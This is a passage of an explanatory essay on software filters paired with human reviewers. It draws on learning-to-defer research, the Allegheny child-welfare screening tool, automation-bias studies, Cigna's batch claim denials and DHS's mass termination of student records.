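Here $x$ is the information the software has about a case, $y$ is the truth, $h(x)$ is the software's answer and $m$ is the reviewer's. The hand-over rule $r(x)$ equals 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the software keeps it. Each bold $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in its braces is true and 0 if not, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all cases. The loss is the share of cases that the software keeps and gets wrong, plus the share that it hands over and the reviewer gets wrong. The best rule hands a case over when the reviewer is at least as likely as the software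 to be right.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) prove in *Predict Responsibly* that rejection with a fixed penalty is a special case of deferring to a reviewer, in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every input. They give the example of a model that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send these to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. Likewise, if reviewers are biased against a group, a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

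In the earlier cost example, the band for review depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose that, like those in the previous section's invented agency, they confirm 90% of true cases and 5% of false ones, whatever the filter's score. A review then costs £20 plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes, and the band narrows from 1–96% to about 2.5–67%. Above 67%, reviewers would wrongly reject so many true cases that acting at once is cheaper. Yet nearly a third of the actions just above that threshold would be wrong. If a designer finds this unacceptable, £500 was too low an estimate of the cost of a wrong action.

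Much of the evidence for learning to defer comes from simulated reviewers. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts in their chest X-ray experiments. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, came closer to practice. It learns from past cases when to trust a diagnostic model and when to defer to clinicians, based on the model's score. On archived British breast-screening data, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, missed no more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. These results were calculated from past cases, so they could not show how clinicians would behave if they received only the cases CoDoC passed on.

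More recent work also allows for reviewers whose availability or accuracy changes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method on experts who are not always available and whose accuracy drifts between perfect and random. It mentions workload, fatigue and shifting subject matter as causes of such changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) bases each hand-over on the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers, so it does not need to assume how accuracy will change. Keeping such a record requires knowing the right answers soon after the decision. A hospital may get them from a biopsy, but a benefit agency would have to pay somebody to repeat a sample of its reviews.

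### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers who rely on the filter's data repeat any errors in it. The designer therefore has to decide what extra information to give them, such as an interview, a further test or the full document behind a summary, and allow them time to use it. In their model, Madras and colleagues assume that the reviewer has such information, and they design the hand-over rule to make use of it.

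Designers must also decide whether to show reviewers the filter's score. Raghu and colleagues added the algorithm's grade to the doctors' grades and reached the same conclusions about triage, but they combined the grades by formula, so their analysis doesn't show how seeing a score would affect a doctor's judgment. Hiding the score isn't enough to make reviewers' judgments independent, because they know the filter flagged every case on the shortlist. Mixing in some unflagged cases, as a 2026 literature review did, hides which cases were flagged.

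### A filter for a literature review

In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed research on how language models judge whether software works correctly. Their database searches found 2,245 different records, too many for two people to screen. They had Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, read each title and abstract and mark the record as include, maybe or exclude. They instructed the model to keep any record it could not confidently rule out. It kept 178 and discarded 2,067.

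The two researchers then screened all 178 records that the model had kept and a random sample of 207 that it had discarded, 385 in total, without seeing the model's labels or each other's decisions. After settling their disagreements, they found 115 relevant records, of which the model had kept 114. They report this as a recall (sensitivity) of 99.1%.

That figure overstates the share of relevant records the filter kept. The check included every relevant record the filter kept but only a tenth of its discards, so a missed record had about a one-in-ten chance of being counted. One miss among the 207 re-read discards implies about nine more among the 1,860 that nobody re-read. The filter would then have kept 114 of about 124 relevant records, or 92%. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single miss. Mughal and Bilal calculate that the unread discards could contain roughly zero to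 50 relevant records, which would put the sensitivity between about 69% and 99%. They list this as a threat to the review's validity.

The human decisions used as the reference for the check were also uncertain. The two researchers disagreed on whether to keep about 10% of the records. The one missed record was borderline, and they decided to include it only after discussing the full text. If they had excluded it, the reported recall would have been 100%.

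Reading the full texts also reduced the number of true cases, since only 54 of the 114 different papers that reached this stage met the criteria. Most of the others used a language model in software testing, but not to decide whether the result was correct, and this difference is hard to see in an abstract. If the nine missing records met the criteria at the same rate, about four of them would have belonged in the review. A later search through citations added 29 papers, and such a search can recover work that a filter has wrongly discarded.

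This design was reasonable for a literature review. The researchers read 385 records instead of 2,245 and published the model's decisions, so others can check the records it discarded. A hospital could hardly accept the same uncertainty about how many tumours its filter had missed.

### The same filter without reviewers

Mughal and Bilal's filter was meant to be over-inclusive, and at most 54 of the 178 records it kept belonged in the review. If the shortlist had gone straight into the analysis, about 70% of the papers analysed would not have belonged there. The filter would have followed its instructions correctly, but they were written on the assumption that somebody would read the shortlist.

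In the cost example, a filter that feeds reviewers flags every case with more than a 1% chance of being true. If the agency dismisses the reviewers and lets each flag trigger the action, a case with a 5% chance costs it £475 on average, although simply clearing the case would cost £100. Without review, acting is cheaper than clearing only when

$$p > \frac{500}{500 + 2000} = 20\%$$

so the threshold should rise from 1% to 20%. An agency that removes the reviewers and leaves the software untouched has therefore changed the system for the worse twice, once by losing the review and again by keeping a threshold that made sense only with it.

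Raising the threshold fixes only the second mistake. A case with exactly a 20% chance of being true costs £400 whether the agency acts or not, compared with £20 when a reliable reviewer could look at it. The agency also needs accurate probabilities around 20%, which nobody had reason to check while reviewers saw all such cases.

If the reviewers are removed, a new threshold may not be enough for a filter trained by learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple filter that cannot fit two groups of cases at once. If reviewers judge one group perfectly, training makes the filter concentrate on the other, and the pipeline does better than it would with a filter trained on both. Their method also has a setting that discourages the filter from learning cases the reviewers get right. Without the reviewers, the filter has to decide the cases it never learned to judge, so the agency would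 need to train a new one.

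## Why do expert reviewers catch errors that the filter makes?

Reviewers catch a filter's errors when they can find out something the filter could not. They may look at information outside its data, notice that a record is wrong, understand what an entry means in context, or ask the person concerned. The best evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault showed staff wrong risk scores and researchers could later check how staff had used them.

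### Information outside the filter's data

Teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours call the hotline when they suspect child abuse or neglect. For each report, called a referral, staff decide whether to "screen in" the family, which means the county investigates. Since August 2016, staff have also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. This model estimates risk from county records, such as earlier referrals, criminal history and use of public mental health services.

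What the caller has just said has little or no effect on the score. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, watched staff at work and interviewed them. One caseworker complained that even an allegation that a father had killed the mother in front of the children would make no difference to the score. Another had a report that a mother had withheld her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended no investigation, but the caseworker intended to override it because the allegation was serious and had been reported before. New information can also be a reason to doubt a high score. In one caseworker's example, the county had just investigated a family and found the parents coping well. An anonymous caller then repeated the allegation, and the tool again rated the family as high-risk.

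Hotline staff have both the county records that the tool uses and the caller's account, so they have information that the tool lacks. The extra information can also come from a second database. The British tax authority, for example, at first checked its travel data against employment records.

Extra information can be biased too. Several caseworkers thought that people report Black families more readily than white ones. One was handling the case of a fifteen-year-old who had not seen a dentist for five years and needed nine root canals. The dentist knew this but had not reported the family, and the caseworker thought this was because the boy was white. Callers' reports are separate from the county's database, but they have their own errors, which reviewers have to allow for.

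### When the record is wrong

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what happened when the tool itself got the records wrong. The tool uses one model to predict whether a child will be placed in foster care after an investigation, and another to predict whether someone will report the child again. Staff see the highest score that either model gives any child in the referral. If any child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen displays a "mandatory" flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the referral without an investigation.

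After the launch, the county discovered that some live database queries had returned zeros where records existed, so a family with several earlier referrals could appear to have none. The researchers compared the score that staff had seen with one recalculated later from the correct data. Some of the differences arose instead because facts about a case, such as who the suspected abuser was, had changed in the meantime.

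The sample consisted of 11,802 referrals. It left out those without a score, those that the law required the county to investigate, and those concerning families already under investigation, since staff had no decision to make about them. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, they would have treated referrals with similar displayed scores alike, whether or not those scores were right. They did not:

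| What staff saw | Recalculated result | Share investigated | Share of investigated families accepted for services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Score of 11–15 | The same or lower | Around 30% | 15% |
| Mandatory flag | All such referrals | 66% | Not reported |
| Mandatory flag | Flag displayed by mistake | 57% | Not reported |

When the displayed score was too low, staff were about twice as likely to order an investigation. Referrals that deserved a mandatory flag had about the same chance of an investigation whatever score staff saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

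The outcomes suggest that staff were right to investigate these families. The county accepts a family for services when an investigation finds that the family needs help, and it accepted families far more often when the displayed score had been too low. The investigators who make that decision work in other offices and never see the score, so a wrong score could not have influenced them directly.

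Staff did take the tool into account. After the launch, they investigated 71% of referrals whose recalculated score called for a mandatory flag, up from 58% before, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records was a key reason for the result. The live queries returned zeros, but anyone who opened the county's data system could see the correct history. A caseworker who had read about several earlier referrals could judge the risk to be high without realising that the score was wrong. Caseworkers also form a recommendation before they run the tool, as Cheng and colleagues describe, and this probably helped too. Neither explanation has been tested directly, because the study used past decisions and could not vary the conditions.

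It is also unclear whether newer staff would do as well, because many of the call workers had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to reading the raw records. The tool displayed a score without the data behind it. If it had also shown the data, staff might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the tool's summary and stopped opening the files.

### What the follow-up study changed

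In 2022 the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, published a more rigorous analysis with almost the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It covers 12,680 referrals from before the launch and 10,946 from after it, and adjusts for month, allegation type and staff member.

The displayed score exactly matched the recalculated score in only 22% of referrals. It was too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Most of the differences were small, but of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried a mandatory flag, 1,958 appeared without one.

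The fault did not affect referrals at random, which complicates the comparison. Among referrals with the same recalculated score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher if the displayed score had been too low. But once investigated, these families also had nearly three times the odds of being accepted for services or having an old case reopened, so they were at higher risk than even the corrected score indicated. Some of the difference between 60% and 30% therefore reflects more serious cases, and staff may have been responding to how serious the cases were without correcting any particular error. Still, they must have learned this from something other than the displayed score.

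The evidence is much weaker for scores that were too high. In the first study, staff treated these referrals much like correctly scored ones, except in the highest band. The follow-up found only 41 mistaken mandatory flags, so the difference between 66% and 57% could easily be due to chance. Weak evidence suggests that staff deferred to the mistaken flags, which would be an example of automation bias, covered in the next section.

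Staff in Allegheny were best at catching cases that the software had scored too low. This limits how far the result applies to fraud detection or content moderation, where a reviewer's main task is to reject false flags. Staff could catch the low-scored cases only because they saw every referral. If the county had let the tool close low-scoring referrals automatically, nobody would have reviewed them.

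### Words without their context

In the autumn of 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was trying to hire 10,000 new officers by the end of the year. It used an AI tool to identify applicants with police experience, who needed only four weeks of online training instead of an eight-week course in person. According to Police1's *AI screening error led to ICE hires being deployed while undertrained*, the tool reportedly selected applicants because their résumés contained the word "officer". These included compliance officers, who check that a company follows its rules, and people who had written only that they hoped to become ICE officers.

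ICE discovered the problem more than a month into the recruitment drive, then introduced manual résumé reviews and recalled the affected recruits for the full course. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error* reports that the system had classified most new applicants as law enforcement officers. It also says that field offices give recruits further instruction, so those affected had probably received some more training. Nobody has published how many people were sent out with too little preparation.

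All of this comes from a single NBC News report, which relied on two anonymous officials, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*. The three articles repeat the officials' account without independently confirming it, and they give no figures on how well the manual reviews worked. However, this type of error is plausible, and a person reading the whole line of a résumé would rarely make it.

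Records in Allegheny can mislead in a similar way. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account of research by Cheng and colleagues, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents were abusing drugs. The worker considered a prison term that had ended ten years earlier irrelevant to the present. In another case, a family's long history with county services produced the maximum score of 20. The caseworker still wanted to close the referral, because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing.

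A reviewer can understand a job title from the same document that the filter has already processed, so this advantage over the filter may not last. A current language model would probably know what a compliance officer does, so ICE might have avoided the error with better software. The Allegheny tool, however, could not have taken into account what a caller had said without being given the call, even with better software.

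### Asking the person concerned

Sometimes the missing fact isn't in any file. The closest hotline staff come to asking the people concerned is a preliminary visit. If a report has gaps or involves a child under four, the supervisor can send a caseworker to check on the family before deciding whether to investigate.

The investigation goes much further. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe how an investigator visits the home, speaks to people such as teachers and other relatives, and may collect medical information, all within 60 days. In the first Allegheny study, 63% of investigations before the tool's launch and 56% afterwards ended without the county accepting the family for services or connecting it to an open case. Hotline staff had considered each of these referrals serious enough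 to investigate, but the investigation led to a different conclusion. These referrals weren't necessarily all mistakes, since a family may have had a real problem that it had already solved.

The agents who review Universal Credit claims also depend on asking claimants for information. For example, a bank balance above the permitted limit may belong to a relative, and the claimant is often the only person who can explain this and provide proof.

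The evidence for this mechanism is less direct than for the others. The Allegheny studies do not compare reviewers who could contact the family with reviewers who could not, so they cannot separate the effect of asking from the effect of an experienced investigator looking at the case again. A child-protection visit can also frighten a family that has done nothing wrong, so an agency has good reason to use the information in its files first.

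### How reviewers changed racial gaps

Cheng and colleagues calculated that the Allegheny tool, used alone, would have sent 71% of Black children and 51% of white children for investigation, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, and the gaps changed only slightly. Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they counted referrals, which can involve several children, and compared those that included a Black child with all others.

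| Study and decision-maker | Black children investigated | White or other children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues: tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Stapleton and colleagues: staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Stapleton and colleagues: staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Fogliato and colleagues: tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 |
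| Fogliato and colleagues: staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues: staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |

The second comparison is fairer to the tool. Stapleton and colleagues assumed that the tool would trigger an investigation of every child with a score of 15 or more, which would have meant many more investigations than staff ordered. Fogliato and colleagues kept the number of investigations the same, and the advantage of keeping staff in charge shrank from almost 11 points to 6. They found a larger difference for poverty. The tool alone would have led to investigations of 65% of referrals from poorer neighbourhoods and 54% of the rest, whereas staff using it investigated 58% and 57%.

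Few of the staff were trying to reduce the racial gap. Some said they did not look at race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap unintended. Most interviewees thought the tool scored families with long records in public systems too high, and in Allegheny those are more often Black families. A caseworker who discounted an old record because it had no bearing on the current allegation would therefore reduce the gap without considering race.

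A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, because the groups may differ in how many children are in danger. Cheng and colleagues first found that the tool was more accurate than staff, at 51.0% against 46.5%. With corrected data, the tool was 48.4% accurate and staff 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Both comparisons also measure accuracy by the outcomes that the tool predicts, whereas staff are trying to judge whether a child is safe now.

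Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison with the tool alone as "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They study how decisions changed when staff received it. In 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by about 3 points, from about 11. The improvement came mainly from the highest-risk referrals, where an investigation became the default. Missed cases, in which staff closed a referral and the child entered foster care within six months, became rarer for both groups.

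Two of the three authors built the tool, and both have interests in a company that sells data analysis. Their result also differs from that of Fogliato and colleagues, who found the gap unchanged. The newer study covers many more years, which makes a small change easier to detect, but its result depends on the assumption that nothing else affected the gap when the tool arrived. The study's objection matters less for an agency considering removing its reviewers, because removing them would make the hypothetical case real.

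The findings are compatible because the tool's default could correct some of the staff's errors while the staff corrected some of the tool's. This would be expected if the two tend to make mistakes on different cases.

A field experiment by Grimon and Mills, *Better Together* (2025), supports this reading with a stronger design. Child-protection workers elsewhere in the United States received access to a risk score at random, so the comparison does not depend on what else changed over time. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries, and the pattern suggested that the score freed workers to focus on other important details of the allegations. Access also reduced racial gaps among low-risk children, although only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black. The experiment tested the effect of giving reviewers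 a score but did not test what happens when an agency removes them.

### Separate information matters more than skill

Hotline staff in Allegheny were not clearly better than the tool at predicting what would happen to children. They did not normally learn how their cases turned out, so they had little chance to improve. Yet they dealt sensibly with thousands of wrong scores. A plausible explanation is that they had access to the caller's account and the correct records, while superior judgement is unlikely to be the reason.

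In the earlier example of a hypothetical agency whose reviewers trusted the filter's faulty records, halving the reviewers' own error rate would prevent only about 250 of the 10,450 wrong actions, but a correct second record could prevent about 9,450.

Reviewers still need skill to know which file to open and what an entry in it means. But even a skilled reviewer cannot detect some of the filter's errors using only the filter's data, while a reviewer of ordinary ability may be able to catch them by making one telephone call. An agency that can afford either a training course or access to a second source of records should usually buy the access.

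## When does human review fail to catch errors?

A second source of information doesn't help reviewers who have already accepted the filter's answer or who have about a second to decide. Experiments have measured how a machine's suggestion and the mix of cases on a shortlist affect competent people's judgement. In two American examples, one involving an insurer's denials and the other foreign students' records, reviewers appear to have approved whole lists without judging the cases on them.

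### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a rating presented as an AI system's suggestion, though no such system existed. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

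| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were incorrect, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was. This last finding matters most for a two-stage pipeline, because a filter's mistaken flag also makes an item look more suspicious than it is.

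Not all of the wrong answers were due to automation bias, since the radiologists also misjudged about a fifth of the images when the suggestion was right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, uses a stricter measure, counting a mistake as automation bias only if the trainee's answer matches the AI's wrong one. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment had a suggestion for every image, so the table compares their results with right and wrong suggestions but doesn't include results without any.

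Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that the experiment's system made 12 errors in 40 cases, far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in hospitals. A more accurate system would mislead them less often, but each error might be harder to catch because they would have had less reason to be suspicious.

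### Do experience and training protect reviewers?

Studies differ on whether experience protects reviewers from a filter's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on 20 scans of brain arteries, which each reader assessed once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the artery wall. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions, so the false marks apparently did not sway them. However, each group had only about three readers, so one cautious specialist could have changed the result, and the sample is too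 small to conclude that senior staff are immune.

People can also overlook something because the software has not flagged it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. In a two-stage pipeline, reviewers never see unflagged cases, so they cannot make this particular error. But they can make a similar one within a flagged case if the software highlights one entry in a long file and they read only that entry.

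Training may not prevent reviewers from missing errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language model advice with serious errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

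Automation bias may also depend less on machines than its name suggests. In another experiment covered by the review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Replacing the filter's score with a colleague's opinion would therefore not make a reviewer more independent. A more promising method is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see anyone else's, as the hotline staff in Allegheny did.

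### Rare targets and long lists of false flags

Reviewers can miss things even without any suggestion from a machine, especially when what they are looking for is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. The tools were no harder to see, but people who rarely found one gave up searching sooner.

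Trained specialists also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known results to the regular workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers there, compared with about 12% when the same images were part of a test set in which half the cases were cancers.

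A filter counteracts the prevalence effect by making true cases more common among those a reviewer sees. In the invented agency with a million cases, a reviewer who opened files at random would find a true case about once in 200 files, while nearly one in five cases on the filter's shortlist is true. The filter should therefore make reviewers more likely to recognise a true case when they see one, as well as saving them time. However, later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) suggest that people answer "yes" more readily as targets become more common, so they miss fewer targets but also report more that are not there.

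Many tests ignore how the prevalence of true cases affects reviewers' accuracy. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) set out to study this effect in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, using a set of mammograms in which half were from women with cancer. In routine screening, radiologists find about five cancers in every 1,000 women. An organisation that tests its radiologists on a set with a much higher proportion of cancers may greatly underestimate the share they miss in routine work.

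Human review can also fail when a filter has poor precision, because reviewers learn that most of its flags are false. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false and it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A doctor who has seen seven false alarms for each real one has good reason to pay less attention to the next. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about prescriptions. Many of those decisions were surely right, but a doctor who dismisses warnings out of habit will also dismiss important ones.

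Suppose the invented agency's reviewers become dismissive in this way and confirm 70% of the true flags instead of 90%, and 2% of the false ones instead of 5%. The agency's wrong actions fall from 995 to about 400, but the true cases its reviewers reject triple from 450 to 1,350. By the usual measures, the agency would seem more careful. Appeals would not reveal the problem either, because people do not appeal against penalties they did not receive. A high rejection rate therefore does not prove that reviewers are reading the files.

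A very precise filter can create the opposite problem. If 98% of its flags are right, the reviewer is looking for the rare 2% that are wrong. The luggage experiments did not test this, but the prevalence effect suggests that reviewers would miss many of the mistakes. Airport security software deals with rare targets by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into real X-rays. A benefit agency could likewise plant a few files with known mistakes among the flagged ones and count how many its reviewers catch.

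### Do people and AI do worse together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than whichever of the two did better alone, though they did considerably better than people without AI. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and it was larger for decisions than for creative tasks such as writing, where combinations tended to help. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

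A trial in Sánchez's review follows the second pattern. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access evidently failed to use much of what it could have provided.

Such results might seem to be an argument for removing the human stage whenever the software is more accurate. But most of the pooled experiments did not test a filter followed by review. A person received the machine's advice on every case and then gave a single answer. Dividing the work between two stages makes a large difference in the invented agency, if both err independently:

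| Who decides | Wrong actions | Missed cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 19,900 | 500 | 20,400 |
| Reviewers alone, on all million cases | 49,750 | 500 | 50,250 |
| Filter, then reviewers | 995 | 950 | 1,945 |

Adding the reviewers removes nine-tenths of the filter's errors, even though they are less accurate than the filter. Even if half of the false flags came from faulty records that the reviewers trusted, the total would be about 11,400 errors, still well below the filter's total. These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured in an experiment, but they show that a less accurate second stage can be worth having.

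The average also gives little information about which errors matter. A pipeline that wrongly penalises fewer people but misses more fraud could score worse on overall accuracy, even though its designers might have wanted that trade-off. The participants seldom had the kind of separate information that helped staff in Allegheny. Still, the meta-analysis shows that adding a person doesn't guarantee better decisions. An organisation has to measure both the filter alone and the whole pipeline on its own cases, and count false positives and false negatives separately.

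### Cigna's batch denials

The participants in these experiments all looked at their cases. Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, often did not, according to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 article by Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum, a subscription news service, and Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. In the system it describes, called PxDx, software compared the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged the claim if the two were not on Cigna's list of accepted pairs. A Cigna doctor then signed the denials in batches.

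Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that denying 50 claims took about ten seconds and that the doctors did not open the patients' files. Few patients were likely to get a denial overturned, since Cigna had expected only about 5% to appeal when it considered adding one test to the system.

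Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, applied to a limited number of low-cost tests and procedures, and let the company pay most claims faster. Cigna also argued that the check did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment.

The reply is partly persuasive, because if the only question is whether two codes match, a doctor has little to add and a few more seconds would make no difference. But in that case the signature isn't a medical review, and the company could not rely on it where a policy or a law requires one. A denial after treatment can still leave the patient or the hospital with the bill. The average time per claim measures only how briefly the doctors looked, so it is hard to tell how many of the denials were wrong.

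Policyholders sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, including the argument that the insurance plans had promised a decision by a medical director. At that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked.

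### 735 students in fifteen minutes

In March 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began checking the names of nearly 1.3 million foreign students against the National Crime Information Center, a national police database. Most of what is known about the operation comes from Andre Watson, a senior DHS official, whom Judge Ana Reyes questioned in court that April. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025), Watson agreed that the database also lists missing persons and people who were arrested but never convicted. He accepted that a match alone would be a poor reason to end a student's record, but said his staff had carried out "a case-by-case review".

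His staff did some real checking. Between 10 and 20 federal employees, helped by contractors, spent two to three weeks running the names through the database. They found more than 16,000 matches and reduced them first to 13,900 and then to about 6,400. Watson said they were confirming that the two records belonged to the same person, so that a student called John Smith would not suffer for another John Smith's arrest. They seem to have done this well, because a later quality check found only 23 false matches.

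Human review thus removed about 60% of the flags, a share that would suggest the review was working well. But confirming a student's identity did not establish whether the police record justified ending their studies. Watson said that his staff had also sorted the matches by charge and outcome. Yet the list included Akshar Patel, the student who had brought the case, whose entry read "case dismissed". The police had stopped him for speeding and cited him for reckless driving, and he had already disclosed this to the government at least twice.

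The emails that the judge read out in court show how quickly the last two steps went for the batch that contained Patel's name:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 April, 4:58 pm | Watson sends the State Department a list of 735 students |
| 2 April, 3:35 pm | The State Department returns the list in two parts, asks how to prioritise revoking the visas of the first group, and asks DHS to terminate the records of the second, who have no valid visa |
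| 2 April, 3:50 pm | A DHS division chief orders staff to terminate the records of everyone on the list |

The State Department had the list for less than 23 hours. DHS answered the department's email in 15 minutes, with an order that also covered the first group, whose records the department had not asked it to terminate in that email. Fifteen minutes for 735 students is about 1.2 seconds each, the same as the average at Cigna. A later section examines journalists' reports of similarly hasty checks of military targets.

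Judge Jeffrey White, who heard related cases in California, concluded from Watson's testimony that the only individual assessment was whether the two records belonged to the same person. His ruling, quoted in Reason's *Trump's Mass Cancellation of Student Visas*, attributes the 15 minutes to the State Department, but the emails show that they were DHS's. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* is more cautious, saying it remains unclear whether case-by-case review at either department spared anyone. Watson's account of sorting by charge leaves that possibility open, but no student is known to have been spared this way.

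The government's lawyer argued that terminating a record was only a "red flag" for universities to look into and did not change whether a student was in the country lawfully. Reyes replied that DHS could have written to the universities instead. White also rejected the argument, because DHS tells the public that students lose their permission to work when it terminates their records for failing to maintain their status. Patel's record gave "failure to maintain status" as the reason for termination. The lawyer conceded that this was the wrong menu option and said he did not know who had selected it.

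According to Reason, Immigration and Customs Enforcement terminated about 4,700 student records and restored them after students sued across the country. In May 2025, Judge White barred the government from reversing the restorations or arresting the students while the cases continued. A DHS spokeswoman quoted in Axios' *Trump administration can't yank foreign students' visas, judge says* (2025) said that the ruling "delays justice" and that she expected a higher court to overturn it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later suspended parts of the order at the government's request and modified it accordingly in November 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*, the case is ongoing, and the government may now arrest these students only on the basis of new information unrelated to the terminations.

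### Can a rule requiring human review do harm?

Cigna could cite a doctor's signature, and DHS could cite a case-by-case review. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that such assurances can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, and some require that people be free to override the algorithm's advice. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight without defining the term. Courts and regulators have since had to work out what it requires, as a later section explains.

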